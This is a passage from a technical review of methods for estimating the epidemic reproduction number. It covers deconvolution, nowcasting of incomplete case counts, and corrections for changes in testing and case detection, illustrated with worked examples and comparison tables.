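3. assigns the reports to infection dates, in proportion to the estimated infections on each date multiplied by the probability of the corresponding delay
4. adds up the reports assigned to each date, and divides by the share of that date's infections that should have appeared by now
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new estimate.

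This avoids the mistake in random subtraction, because step 3 takes the course of the epidemic into account. The estimates also can't become negative. But after too many repetitions, the infection curve starts to reproduce random variation in the reports, so the stopping point affects how smooth the curve is. For the latest dates, step 4 divides by a very small share, which magnifies errors.

estimateR passes the infections to EpiEstim to calculate R. It then repeats the whole procedure on randomly altered versions of the data to obtain a 95% interval. Scire and colleagues tested it on five simulated patterns of R, with a median delay of 14 days and 100 simulated epidemics for each pattern. When the reports had no extra noise, the intervals nearly always contained the true R, except around abrupt changes, which the method slightly smoothed. With noise like that in national COVID-19 data,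 the intervals contained the true R 85% of the time in the scenario where it fell steadily.

They also simulated outbreaks in which the delay gradually changed. When they assumed a constant delay, the estimates were accurate only for the part of the outbreak when that delay was about right. estimateR can use a delay that varies over time, but someone has to keep measuring the delay.

### EpiNow2

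EpiNow2 works in the opposite direction. It generates possible histories of R and infections, calculates the reports they would produce, and keeps those that agree with the data. CDC uses it for its published influenza estimates. *Model definition*, part of the package's documentation, describes the standard version:

1. Infections grow or shrink exponentially before the first report, at a rate that matches the first value of R.
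2. Each day, log R changes by an amount drawn from a Gaussian process.
3. The renewal equation turns R and past infections into new infections.
4. The delay distribution turns infections into expected reports, with adjustments for unreported infections, days of the week and incomplete recent counts.
5. Actual reports vary around the expected number according to a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson distribution.

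A program called Stan then samples combinations of all the unknown quantities by Markov chain Monte Carlo, drawing each in proportion to how plausible it is given the data. Each sample contains a complete history of infections and R. The credible interval for R therefore includes uncertainty about infections, and can also include uncertainty about the delay and generation interval.

The Gaussian process in step 2 controls how quickly R can change. According to EpiNow2's *Gaussian Process implementation details*, the default prior puts the typical daily change in R at roughly 1% or less. The prior's length scale is about 21 days, which gives daily changes one week apart a correlation of 0.89 and changes three weeks apart a correlation of 0.48. R therefore tends to keep moving in the same direction for weeks. A sudden fall from 1.5 to 0.75 is about 70 times the typical daily change on the logarithmic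 scale, so the model will spread it over several days unless the data strongly contradict this.

The prior matters most for the latest days, because few of the infections from those days appear in the data yet. By default, the estimate starts from the last value of R that the data firmly support. *Model definition* also describes a version in which R returns to its prior mean when data are lacking. *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number* explains that, in a version used in England, the earliest estimates are less reliable because the first week's reports are used both to set the starting values and to fit the model.

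EpiNow2 can be slow, and its sampling sometimes fails. Sampling chains that start from different points should converge on the same combinations of parameter values. When they don't, the results are unreliable, and the analyst has to change the settings and run the model again.

### ConvRt

ConvRt, by Goldwasser and colleagues, keeps the same links between R, infections and reports, but estimates infections and R one after the other. Each step is simpler than estimating both at once, which is difficult because the renewal equation multiplies them together.

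In its first stage, ConvRt deconvolves the reports by modelling daily infections as a spline and choosing the curve that best balances the Poisson probability of the reports against a penalty for bending. The penalty measures bending relative to the number of infections, because otherwise the same setting would either smooth away the epidemic's peak or leave the early weeks too jagged.

In the second stage, ConvRt calculates total infectiousness from these infections and treats it as known. The expected number of reports on day t is then

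d(1) × Λ(t−1) × R(t−1) + d(2) × Λ(t−2) × R(t−2) + …

Only the values of R are now unknown, and each is multiplied by a known number. ConvRt describes R as another spline and fits it to the reports, again with a penalty for bending. This is a form of regression that a computer can solve in seconds. To set the strength of the penalty, ConvRt leaves out every fifth day, predicts the reports for those days from the rest, and picks the strength that predicts them best.

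Fitting R to the reports also reduces the effect of mistakes in the first stage. The generation interval and the delay spread an error in one day's infections over many days, so it has little influence. But the confidence intervals are calculated as if the infections, delay and generation interval were known exactly, so they leave out some of the uncertainty.

### Steadying the latest days

Near the end of the data, the reports and the ordinary smoothness penalty do little to keep the infection curve from swinging up or down. Jahja and colleagues dealt with this by making the end of the curve a straight line and adding a penalty that grows stronger towards the present. ConvRt applies both ideas to R instead of to infections. Holding R constant still allows an epidemic to keep growing or shrinking, whereas holding infections constant implies that R is close to one.

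ConvRt's extra penalty is the sum of the squared daily changes in R, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is one divided by the share of infections that should have reached the data by now. For influenza, Goldwasser and colleagues assume a delay with a mean of 5.7 days and a standard deviation of 2.3 days. About 95% of infections then appear within ten days, 10% within three days and 2% within two. These shares give weights of about 1, 10 and 50, so the penalty pulls the latest values of R strongly towards a constant.

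The analyst still has to choose the overall strength of the penalty. ConvRt tries different strengths on data up to each of the past seven days and checks which best predicts the next day's reports. But the next day's reports contain almost no information about R in the latest days. Suppose a hospital system expects 1,000 influenza admissions tomorrow, and R has been 10% higher than estimated for the past two days. Only about 2% of tomorrow's admissions will come from infections in those two days, so the error changes the expected total by about two admissions, far less than the random variation of around 32.

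Goldwasser and colleagues found that a wide range of penalty strengths predicted about equally well, even when the test was extended to 14 days. Yet the choice of strength could change the conclusion about R. On 31 December 2023, influenza transmission in the United States was falling sharply. The estimate for that date could fall much too far with a weak penalty, and it showed almost none of the decline with a strong one. The automatically chosen strength happened to give an R just below one. Four weeks later, with the preferred overall smoothness, every strength gave a nearly flat R slightly below one.

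The better assumption depends on what happens next. As R climbed in October 2022, extending the recent trend gave better estimates than holding R constant. After the peak in mid-November, extending the trend gave estimates that were too high, because the reports did not yet show the decline. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking at the results for all reasonable penalty strengths. A health department that considers a missed surge worse than a false alarm could then use a weaker penalty when R seems to be rising.

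### Tests of ConvRt

Goldwasser and colleagues compared their own method with five others on six simulated datasets. Four came from an earlier study, three with abrupt jumps in R and one with smooth waves. The other two imitated an influenza season, one with an uneven path of R and one with a smooth path but noisier counts. The methods included EpiLPS, which fits a smooth curve to R, and rtestim, which uses trend filtering.

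They measured retrospective errors on all six datasets. For the influenza simulations, they also cut the data off at 18 weekly dates from October to January and scored the estimates for the last seven days before each cutoff. The table's calibration error is the average gap between an interval's stated coverage, from 50% to 95%, and the percentage of days on which the interval contained the true R.

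| Method | Mean error in R, retrospective, six datasets | Mean error in R, real time, uneven / smooth season | Calibration error, real time, percentage points, uneven / smooth season | Time per real-time fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | 0.006–0.038 | 0.041 / 0.025 | 9 / 3 | 2–3 seconds |
| EpiNow2 | 0.008–0.045 | 0.043 / 0.021 | 17 / 5 | 21 minutes |
| estimateR | 0.012–0.052 | 0.072 / 0.042 | 57 / 51 | 1.4 seconds |
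| EpiEstim | 0.035–0.299 | 0.072 / 0.037 | 52 / 36 | under 0.1 seconds |
| EpiLPS | 0.020–0.213 | 0.065 / 0.030 | 58 / 47 | 0.1 seconds |
| rtestim | 0.022–0.214 | 0.067 / 0.051 | 25 / 26 | 0.4 seconds |

ConvRt and EpiNow2 were about equally accurate in real time, and each did slightly better in one season. These small differences could be due to chance, because Goldwasser and colleagues simulated each season only once. They didn't repeat the simulations many times because EpiNow2 was too slow and failed to converge more than half the time. On two of the datasets with jumps, they had to replace its Gaussian process with a random walk.

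The comparison with EpiEstim, EpiLPS and rtestim is less informative because they treated report dates as infection dates, and the test did not shift their estimates back to correct for this. Shifting them by the mean delay would probably have reduced their retrospective errors considerably, but in real time it would have left the most recent days without estimates. estimateR was at a related disadvantage because its estimates stopped five days before each cutoff and the test carried the last value forward.

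ConvRt's clearest advantage over EpiNow2 was in its real-time intervals, whose widths are based on the size of its past revisions. For an estimate three days before the cutoff, for example, it takes earlier estimates made three days before their own cutoffs and measures how far each one was from ConvRt's estimate for the same date once at least two more weeks of data were in. Without this step, nominal 95% intervals contained the true R only 51% of the time on the uneven influenza season, because the standard formula ignores the bias from the extra penalty. Other methods could use the same procedure, but the many repeated fits would take a long time with EpiNow2.

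Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the two methods on real hospital admissions from the 2023/24 influenza season. Nobody knows the true R for that season, so they checked each method's intervals against its own later estimates. ConvRt's 95% bands contained the later estimate 96% of the time, compared with 76% for EpiNow2's. The test favours ConvRt because its bands are designed to cover its own revisions, while EpiNow2's intervals are meant to cover the true R. Both methods also used final counts that were not available at the time, which made the test easier than real monitoring.

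The point estimates differed most around the new year. For 31 December, both methods' later estimates of R were about 0.9, but their real-time estimates were too high, at about 1.0 from ConvRt and 1.1 from EpiNow2. A week later, R was starting to rise again, but EpiNow2's real-time estimate fell below 0.8. ConvRt's stayed flat and had about half the error.

For COVID-19, ConvRt was compared with CovidEstim, a Bayesian model that often took ten hours to fit a single state. The two methods' retrospective estimates for four large US counties were always within 0.1 of each other. ConvRt used CovidEstim's figures for the share of infections that testing had found, so the agreement doesn't show that those figures were right.

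ConvRt's main weakness is that its spline smooths over abrupt changes in R, so its confidence intervals miss the true value near a jump. If the analyst knows the date of the jump, adding a step on that date largely solves the problem. In the three simulations with jumps, this reduced the retrospective errors from 0.016, 0.018 and 0.038 to 0.002, 0.006 and 0.003. In the first days of a lockdown, however, an analyst would know the date of the step but not its size, because few infections from after the lockdown began would have reached the data.

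## Completing counts that are still being reported

Deconvolution starts from report dates. Many health departments also record when each patient fell ill, took a test or entered hospital, and counting cases by one of these earlier dates removes part of the delay. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, note that counts by symptom date leave only the incubation period to work back through. This period is shorter than the whole delay from infection to report and generally doesn't depend on the reporting system. The drawback is right truncation, which leaves the latest counts too low until the remaining reports arrive. A nowcast estimates the final counts.

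### How a steady epidemic seems to shrink

Suppose 110 people fall ill every day. The health department hears of 30% of them by the end of the same day (day 0), 60% by the end of day 1, 85% by the end of day 2 and all of them by the end of day 3. At the end of today, its counts for the last four days are 110, about 94, 66 and 33, which looks like a fall of 70% in three days.

If an analyst treats these counts as infections and uses the earlier generation interval weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, R seems to be 0.85 two days ago, 0.62 yesterday and 0.36 today, although the true value is one throughout. A seven-day window reduces the error, but its estimate of 0.84 still suggests an epidemic under control. The dip also never goes away, because by the time today's count has risen to 66 tomorrow, a new count of 33 will follow it.

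The easiest remedy is to leave out the incomplete days. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most surveillance systems either do this or show the uncorrected counts. Leaving days out loses little information when delays are short, but laboratories often submit virus sequences weeks after the sample was collected. For this reason, the project described in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) asks modellers to estimate each variant's share for each of the past 31 days. Leaving out the incomplete days there would discard about a month of data.

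### The reporting triangle

To correct the counts, an analyst needs to know how quickly reports arrive. The analyst can learn this from records that give both the event date and the report date. These records form a reporting triangle when arranged with a row for each event date and a column for each delay. The triangle below shows what a department might have on a Friday evening.

| Fell ill on | Reported on day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total so far |
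|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 33 | 34 | 27 | 16 | 110 |
| Tuesday | 32 | 33 | 28 | 17 | 110 |
| Wednesday | 34 | 32 | 28 | – | 94 |
| Thursday | 33 | 33 | – | – | 66 |
| Friday | 33 | – | – | – | 33 |

Estimating the delays from all 413 reports makes them look too short. Of these reports, 165 arrived on day 0, or 40%, although the true share is 30%. The recent rows cause this error, because a person who fell ill on Friday can be in the table only with a delay of zero. Correcting the counts with the estimated shares would give 102 for Wednesday, 92 for Thursday and 83 for Friday, so part of the false decline would remain.

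Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe an estimator that avoids this by working backwards from the longest delay:

1. Monday and Tuesday are complete. Of their 220 cases, 187 had arrived by day 2, which is 85%.
2. For Monday to Wednesday, 281 cases had arrived by day 2, and 198 of these by day 1. That is 70.5%, and 70.5% of 85% is 60%.
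3. For Monday to Thursday, 264 cases had arrived by day 1, and 132 of these on day 0. That is 50%, and 50% of 60% is 30%.

Each step uses only the rows that are old enough to show both counts, so the gaps in the recent rows don't affect it. Insurers use the same kind of calculation, called the chain ladder, to account for claims that haven't been reported yet. The method assumes that delays stay the same over time. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox that uses a similar backward calculation, relaxes this assumption by estimating delays from a moving window of recent data.

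Ignoring right truncation can cause large errors in delay estimates. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of the incubation period of COVID-19 in early 2020. Correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean from 3.49 to 4.69 days, and the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days. The error is largest in a fast-growing epidemic, where recent cases make up most of the data, and it can halve the estimated mean.

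No correction can reveal delays longer than the period of observation. The triangle above would look the same if another 12 people fell ill each day and their reports took a month. As Seaman and colleagues explain, an analyst can fit a curve such as a gamma distribution and extend it to longer delays, but a good fit to the short delays doesn't show that the extension is right. For example, some very ill patients may stay on ventilators for weeks before they die, forming a separate group with long delays.

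Missing a constant share of cases would not affect the estimate of R. But if the analyst assumes a maximum delay of three days and leaves slower reports in the older counts, the older counts would be about 122 and the corrected recent ones 110, which again looks like a decline. Lison and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a long maximum delay and dropping every case with a longer one.

### Correcting the latest count

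The simplest nowcast divides the count so far by the share that should have arrived. For Friday this gives 33/0.3 = 110.

The nowcast is uncertain even if the 30% share is exactly right, because the number of people reported on the first day varies by chance. If 110 people fall ill and each has a 30% chance of being reported on the first day, the count has a standard deviation of √(110 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.8. Dividing by 0.3 gives a standard deviation of about 16 for the nowcast, so a rough 95% interval for Friday runs from 79 to 141. The standard deviation is about 9 for Thursday and about 4 for Wednesday.

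Errors in the share itself add to this uncertainty. If the true share for Friday could be anywhere from 25% to 35%, the nowcast could be anywhere from 94 to 132. In a country with 11,000 cases a day instead of 110, chance variation in reporting would shrink to about 1.5% of the nowcast, but the same range of shares would still move it between about 9,400 and 13,200. Having more cases therefore improves the nowcast little unless reporting is also stable.

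Johnson and colleagues turned this calculation into a package called baselinenowcast, which accounts for both kinds of error using the method's past errors. For a series of past dates, it makes a nowcast from the data available at the time and compares the predicted late reports with those that arrived. From these errors it estimates how much late reports vary, separately for today, yesterday and each earlier day. By default it uses data covering three times the maximum delay, half to estimate delays and half to measure errors. It also adjusts for days with no reports so far, for which simple division would give zero cases.

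### Bayesian nowcasting

A Bayesian model can let delays change over time. In Lison and colleagues' version, the expected number in each cell of the triangle is the expected number of cases on the cell's date multiplied by the probability of the cell's delay. The model estimates both from the filled cells, simulates the empty ones, and adds the simulated reports to those already received. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution for each day's final count.

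The model describes delays through hazards, where a hazard is the probability that a case still missing from the records at the start of a day enters them during that day. In the example, the hazards are 30% on day 0, 43% on day 1 (30 of the remaining 70), 62.5% on day 2 and 100% on day 3. On the log-odds scale, each hazard is the sum of a term for the length of the delay, a term for the date of symptoms and a term for the weekday of the report. The symptom-date term lets reporting speed up or slow down from week to week.

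The weekday can greatly affect how many cases are reported promptly. In their simulations, Lison and colleagues made the odds of reporting 80% lower on Sundays than in midweek. For people who fell ill on a Saturday, this would cut the day 1 hazard from 43% to 13%. If Saturday's own reporting was normal, only 39% of cases would be in the records by Sunday evening instead of 60%. With 110 cases, that would be 43 reported, and an analyst who divided 43 by the usual 60% would estimate only 72. With hazards, the cases missed on Sunday stay in the pool of unreported cases and enter the records later in the week.

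Many records have no symptom date. In the Swiss hospital data that Lison and colleagues analysed, it was missing for 33% of 25,831 patients. Leaving these patients out makes the counts too low and distorts the estimate of R if the missing share changes over time. Filling in missing dates by subtracting a random delay from each report date repeats the mistake described in the section on deconvolution, and in simulations it made the peak of the epidemic appear too low.

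The Bayesian model instead gives each case a probability of having a recorded symptom date. It counts the patients without one by report date, and each count must match the total undated cases the model expects from all earlier days. This assumes that patients with and without symptom dates have the same delays. In simulations with 20% to 60% of dates missing, this approach improved nowcasts of cases a week or two later but made no clear difference to R.

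Real counts also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, for instance because a hospital sends several days' reports at once. A negative binomial distribution can represent this overdispersion. Its variance is μ(1 + μ/φ), where μ is the expected count and a smaller φ means more variation. With μ = 33, the standard deviation is 5.7 under a Poisson distribution and 11.9 under a negative binomial with φ = 10, so a low first count is much weaker evidence of a fall in cases when counts are overdispersed.

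Lison and colleagues' methods are now part of epinowcast, a package for the statistical language R. According to the package's introductory guide, its default model has separate parts for the expected number of cases, the reporting delay and the effect of the report date. Users can also add a renewal equation to estimate the reproduction number and the missing counts together.

### Nowcasting first or estimating everything together

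An analyst can complete the counts first and then pass them to a method such as EpiEstim. Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*, using nowcasts from a neural network combined with an epidemic model. Their estimates of R closely followed those from the final data. Keeping the two steps separate is convenient because the analyst can change one without changing the other.

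But EpiEstim treats the completed counts as if they were observed. In the example, a one-day estimate of R for Friday is based on 33 reports, so its relative error is about 1/√33, or 17%. EpiEstim would receive a count of 110 and calculate an error of about 10%. With a seven-day window the gap is smaller because most of the days are complete: the error should be about 4.3%, and EpiEstim would give 3.6%. In both cases the calculation also leaves out uncertainty about the delays and about symptom dates filled in beforehand.

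The remedy is to draw many possible versions of the completed counts, estimate R from each and combine the results. Lison and colleagues used 50 versions for each nowcast. This takes a lot of computing if estimating R is slow, so analysts often either ignore the uncertainty in the completed counts or use a simple method to estimate R.

The first step also has its own assumption about how cases change, and repeating the second step doesn't correct for it. Nowcasting models commonly assume that the expected number of cases follows a random walk, so that tomorrow's most likely value is today's. When few reports have arrived, the nowcast for the latest days is therefore nearly flat. The second step uses these flat counts as data, so its estimate of R is close to one.

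A joint model avoids this by using the renewal equation to predict cases. If R was recently 1.4 and there is no evidence of a change, it predicts that cases will keep growing. Lison and colleagues compared this design with the two-step one on 50 simulated epidemics in each of two scenarios, with an average delay of nine days from symptoms to report. In the first scenario R fell from 2 to 0.8, and in the second it rose from 1 to 1.4 and then fell to 0.8. The two-step estimates drifted towards one at the end of the series, even though the second step assumed that R stays at its recent level. The joint model didn't have this bias and generally had the lowest errors. Replacing the first step's random walk with a version that continued the recent trend removed much, but not all, of the two-step bias.

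At the peak, in the week when R fell from 2 to 0.8, the joint model's estimate of R stayed too high because the reports did not yet show the change. The two-step estimate was closer to the true value, but only because it moves towards one whenever data are scarce. An estimate near one from such a method could therefore mean that the epidemic is levelling off or just that few reports have arrived. With two more weeks of data, the methods gave similar counts.

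Using EpiEstim as the second step made the estimates more volatile and their intervals much too narrow. It also gave no estimate for the last eight days, because the analysts had to shift the results back by the incubation period and half a window.

On the Swiss data, both designs' estimates of R for the most recent week mostly reflected the prior. The incubation period averaged about five days, so even complete symptom counts would have contained little information about transmission in that week. A third approach, which used report dates and did not correct for truncation, depended on its prior for the most recent two weeks or more. Early in the Swiss epidemic, both nowcasting designs predicted too few cases, probably because the first few hospital records made delays look shorter than they were.

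### Tests on German hospital admissions

The largest real-time test took place in Germany, where the government had tied COVID-19 restrictions to the number of hospital patients per 100,000 people in seven days, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. The official figure counted patients by the date a health authority registered their positive test (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*). Someone whose positive test was registered on 1 December and who entered hospital on the 10th therefore raised the figure for 1 December. The data included only 50–60% of the final number on the same day and about 85% after two weeks. More than 3% was still missing after 70 days.

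The thresholds applied to the first published figure, without correction. That figure usually included more than 75% of the final number in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. A first figure of 3 therefore usually led to a final value below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the next threshold, in Saxony.

Eight teams submitted nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, for that day and the 28 days before it. Wolffram and colleagues evaluated them by a plan registered in advance, using the weighted interval score, a measure of error that penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the final value. Most models reduced the error of the uncorrected data by roughly 80%, and the best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, by about 90%. For the most recent few days in each nowcast, which matter most for R, the average of all the models' nowcasts did best.

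Nearly all the models produced intervals that were too narrow. Most teams ignored delays longer than about 40 days, so their nowcasts were slightly too low, and for older dates their intervals often missed the final value. The Ilmenau model allowed for delays of up to 84 days and used the number of positive tests. Its intervals were the most reliable, followed by those of a simple chain-ladder model from Karlsruhe. Both teams based their intervals on past errors. When Wolffram and colleagues scored the models only on reports arriving within 40 days, the Ilmenau model no longer performed best, so part of its advantage came from the choice of target.

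Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, later tried to improve the same nowcasts. They multiplied each model's predicted late reports by a factor based on its past errors and left the reports already received unchanged. If a model had predicted 70 late reports and such predictions had usually been 10% too low, the new prediction would be about 78. This improved the scores and intervals for almost all models. Averaging the models with more weight on the better ones brought small gains with some formulas but worse scores with most. One difficulty is that a recent nowcast can't be fully evaluated until its late reports have arrived, which takes around 40 days in these data.

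Simple methods have performed well. Johnson and colleagues found a programming error in the Karlsruhe model while rebuilding it. On the national data, their version's estimates had 12% less error than the original's. When tested by age group, its 95% intervals contained the final value 96% of the time.

They then tested baselinenowcast on norovirus cases in England, using nowcasts made on 19 Sundays in the winter of 2023/24. The table shows each method's error relative to the package's basic version.

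| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Regression model with smooth curves, developed for these data | 0.65 |
| epinowcast | 0.89 |
| baselinenowcast, basic version | 1.00 |
| baselinenowcast, separate delays for each weekday, about 56 weeks of data | 1.26 |
| baselinenowcast, separate delays for each weekday, 11 weeks of data | 1.51 |
| Repeating last week's counts | 2.29 |

The regression model was clearly better, mainly because its nowcasts for the latest day were less uncertain. Estimating separate delays for each weekday had reduced errors by 7% on the German data, but it made the nowcasts worse here because it needed a longer run of past data, over which norovirus delays had changed. Nineteen weeks from one winter is a small sample, and a department choosing a method would have to test it on its own records.

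### When reporting suddenly slows

All these methods learn reporting delays from past data, so their estimates can be wrong when delays change. Suppose that during a holiday only 20%, 45% and 75% of cases are reported by the end of day 0, 1 and 2, instead of the usual 30%, 60% and 85%. With 110 new cases every day, the counts for the last three days, latest first, are 22, about 50 and about 83. Dividing by the usual shares gives 73, 83 and 97, so a steady epidemic seems to have shrunk by a third, and the estimate of R for the latest day is about 0.75. The 95% interval for the latest count runs from about 48 to 99, which excludes the true value of 110. When normal reporting resumes, the error can go the other way. A model that has just learned the holiday delays would divide the 33 cases reported on day 0 by 0.2 and estimate 165.

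More flexible models can't fully solve this, because the first count depends only on the product of cases and the share reported. A count of 22 fits 110 cases with 20% reported just as well as 73 cases with 30% reported. Until later reports arrive, the model has to rely on its prior to separate cases from the share reported.

The German teams met this problem in several forms. After Easter 2022, unusually few first reports had come in, and the combined nowcast for 19 April was considerably too low. The next day, one model produced an extremely wide interval for Lower Saxony because the delays were shifting, which distorted the mean of the eight models but not their median. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, and most models predicted too few patients. In Bremen, earlier nowcasts turned out too high because the authorities deleted faulty records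 in January 2022. Similarly, every model Johnson and colleagues tested on English norovirus data did badly on 14 January 2024, when reports for the latest two days were unusually low.

An analyst can often spot a slowdown if they sort today's new reports by the date people fell ill. The table compares a normal day in the example with two situations that could each produce a low first count.

| Fell ill | Normal day | Half as many people fell ill today | Reporting at half speed |
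|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Yesterday | 33 | 33 | 17 |
| Two days ago | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| Three days ago | 16 | 16 | 8 |

A real fall in today's cases lowers only the first row, while a general slowdown lowers them all. If reporting runs at half speed, the three older rows add up to 39 reports instead of 77, a gap far too large to be chance. The check fails if the slowdown affects only new patients, for example because hospitals finish old paperwork before starting on new admissions. The analyst then has to wait a day or two for more reports. If fewer people fell ill, the later reports for that date will also be low, but if reporting slowed, more of them than usual will arrive late.

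Holidays are easier to account for because analysts know the dates in advance. Lison and colleagues treated Swiss public holidays as Sundays, so that a model could predict few reports on those days. Analysts can't know in advance when a hospital will be overwhelmed, but the organisers of the German comparison knew of the trouble in Saxony and posted a warning on their website.

A second data source can also help, provided its relationship to the first stays the same. The Ilmenau model predicted the number of hospital patients partly from positive tests. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, a smaller share of people who tested positive needed hospital care, and the model's nowcasts were too high. The models that used only hospital data did not have this problem.

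## Correcting for changes in testing and case detection

Even a perfect nowcast gives only the final number of reported cases. The ascertainment rate, the share of infections that are reported, changes when tests run short, laboratories expand or governments change who can get a test.

### How a changing ascertainment rate distorts R

Let ρ(t) be the ascertainment rate on day t, and ignore reporting delays for now. There are then ρ(t) × I(t) reported cases on day t. An analyst who puts them into the renewal equation in place of infections gets

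apparent R = ρ(t) × I(t) / [w(1) × ρ(t−1) × I(t−1) + w(2) × ρ(t−2) × I(t−2) + …]

If the rate is the same every day, ρ appears in every term above and below the line and cancels out. What remains is I(t)/Λ, the true R, whether health services find 10% of infections or 60%. If the rate changes, today's rate is above the line and earlier rates are below it, so they no longer cancel:

apparent R = true R × today's ascertainment rate / average recent ascertainment rate

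The average covers the past generation interval and gives each day the same weight as in total infectiousness.

Suppose the true R is 1 and everyone infects others exactly five days after catching the disease. Daily infections are then constant, so apparent R is today's ascertainment rate divided by the rate five days ago. If the rate rises by 5% a day, apparent R is 1.05^5, or about 1.28, for as long as the rise lasts. The rate can't exceed 100%, but a rise from 10% could continue for about 47 days.

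If the rate instead doubles overnight and stays at the new level, apparent R is 2 for five days and then returns to 1, because by then the reports from five days earlier also reflect the higher rate. With a seven-day window, the error is smaller but lasts longer. Apparent R peaks at 1.71 on the fifth day and stays above 1 for eleven days.

A changing ascertainment rate can make a steadily growing epidemic look like a shrinking one, which a wrong generation interval cannot do. If the true R is 1.2 and the share of infections that overloaded laboratories detect falls by 4% each day, the apparent R is 0.98.

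Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, simulated changes in testing in a population of one million. When the share of cases detected by testing changed abruptly, estimates of R were briefly wrong by up to a factor of two. Gradual changes caused smaller errors.

### Why case counts alone can't reveal the cause

When reports double overnight and stay at the new level, the ascertainment rate may have doubled, but five days with R at 2, followed by R at 1, would produce exactly the same reports. Reports that grow by 5% a day are consistent with an R of 1.28 and constant ascertainment, an R of 1 and ascertainment rising by 5% a day, or an R of 1.13 and ascertainment rising by about 2.5% a day.

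An analyst can choose almost any history of infections and then calculate the ascertainment rates that make it fit the reported cases. More case data of the same kind doesn't help, and a prior that favours one explanation just determines the answer. For this reason, ConvRt can't estimate R and the ascertainment rate together. Goldwasser and colleagues say that users must supply a changing rate from another source. Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin also found that case data alone were not enough to identify a changing rate (*Incorporating testing volume into estimation of effective reproduction number dynamics*, 2022).

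### Test numbers and test positivity

Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin therefore add the number of tests to their model. They assume that the fraction of infections detected is proportional to the number of tests, so expected cases are proportional to tests multiplied by recent infections. If tests and cases both double, the model's estimate of infections does not increase.

They simulated 100 epidemics in each of three scenarios, one with steady testing and two with testing that rose at different speeds. In one example from each scenario, their model's 95% intervals contained the true R in all 16 weeks. The intervals from a similar model without test numbers contained it in 11 to 16 weeks, and EpiEstim's in 6 to 9. The comparison favours their model, because the simulations generated cases with the same proportional rule that the model assumes. EpiEstim also did badly when testing was steady,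 so much of its error came from something other than changes in testing, such as treating noisy reports as exact counts of infections.

They then applied the models to fifteen California counties. In San Diego, the model without test numbers gave a central estimate of R above one throughout the last five months of 2020, while their own model's central estimate was below one for part of that time.

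The proportional rule fails when the extra tests go to people with a different infection rate. Suppose 1,000 tests find 100 cases. The health department then doubles testing by including people with milder symptoms, of whom only 4% are infected, so 2,000 tests find 140 cases. Infections haven't changed, but reported cases have risen by 40%. The model would predict 200 cases from 2,000 tests, so it would estimate that infections had fallen by 30%. Goldstein and colleagues expect their model to fail if, for example, authorities tell people with symptoms to assume they are infected and not get tested.

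Test positivity, the share of tests that are positive, is also misleading in this example because it falls from 10% to 7%. In *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence*, Chiu and Ndeffo-Mbah (2021) combined positivity with case counts and used antibody surveys to calibrate their model. Positivity and case counts change in opposite directions in the example, and how far their errors cancel depends on who takes the extra tests.

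Positivity can also change when the R estimated from case counts is correct. Pitzer and colleagues point out that positivity falls if more uninfected people get tested, even if the share of infections found stays the same. Slower reporting distorts R but leaves positivity unchanged. Testing records can also be unreliable. In California, the number of negative tests reported rose more than eightfold on 13 March 2020 and another fourfold on 4 April, without a matching rise in cases.

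### Hospital admissions and deaths

Hospitals usually test seriously ill patients even when tests are scarce, so admissions and deaths depend less on testing policy than case counts do. To estimate R from them, an analyst must assume that the share of infected people who enter hospital or die is constant. This share replaces ρ in the formula. If a vaccination campaign reduced the share who die by 2% a day, R from deaths would be about 10% too low with a five-day generation interval. A new variant, better treatment or a change in the age of infected people would also distort the estimate.

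Deaths also lag behind changes in transmission. *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* used deaths and data on people's movements to estimate R, and estimated that it was below one in only 23 states on 1 June 2020. Movement data are available sooner than deaths, but they help only if the relationship between movement and transmission is stable. Masks, for instance, can reduce transmission without changing how much people move.

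### Antibody surveys

Antibodies usually remain in the blood for months after an infection, so blood samples can show how many people have had a disease. If the share of people with antibodies in a city of one million rises from 5% to 8% between two surveys, about 30,000 people caught the disease in between. If health services reported 6,000 cases over the same period, the ascertainment rate was 20%. These surveys are too slow for tracking R directly, but they can provide the ascertainment rate that other methods need.

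CovidEstim uses antibody surveys indirectly, through the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die). *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states* (Chitwood, Russi and colleagues, 2022) fits the model to reported cases and deaths. It converts deaths into infections using a fatality rate that other researchers had estimated by comparing deaths with antibody surveys. At the paper's average rate of 0.5%, 100 deaths imply 20,000 infections. If health services reported 4,000 of those infections as cases, they detected 20%.

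If the fatality rate were really 1%, there would be only 10,000 infections and the ascertainment rate would be 40%. But R would hardly change, because this halves each day's infections. Chitwood and colleagues confirmed that R depended only weakly on the assumed fatality rate. A fatality rate that changes over time is more of a problem. CovidEstim allows for higher mortality in early 2020, but not for later changes in the age of infected people.

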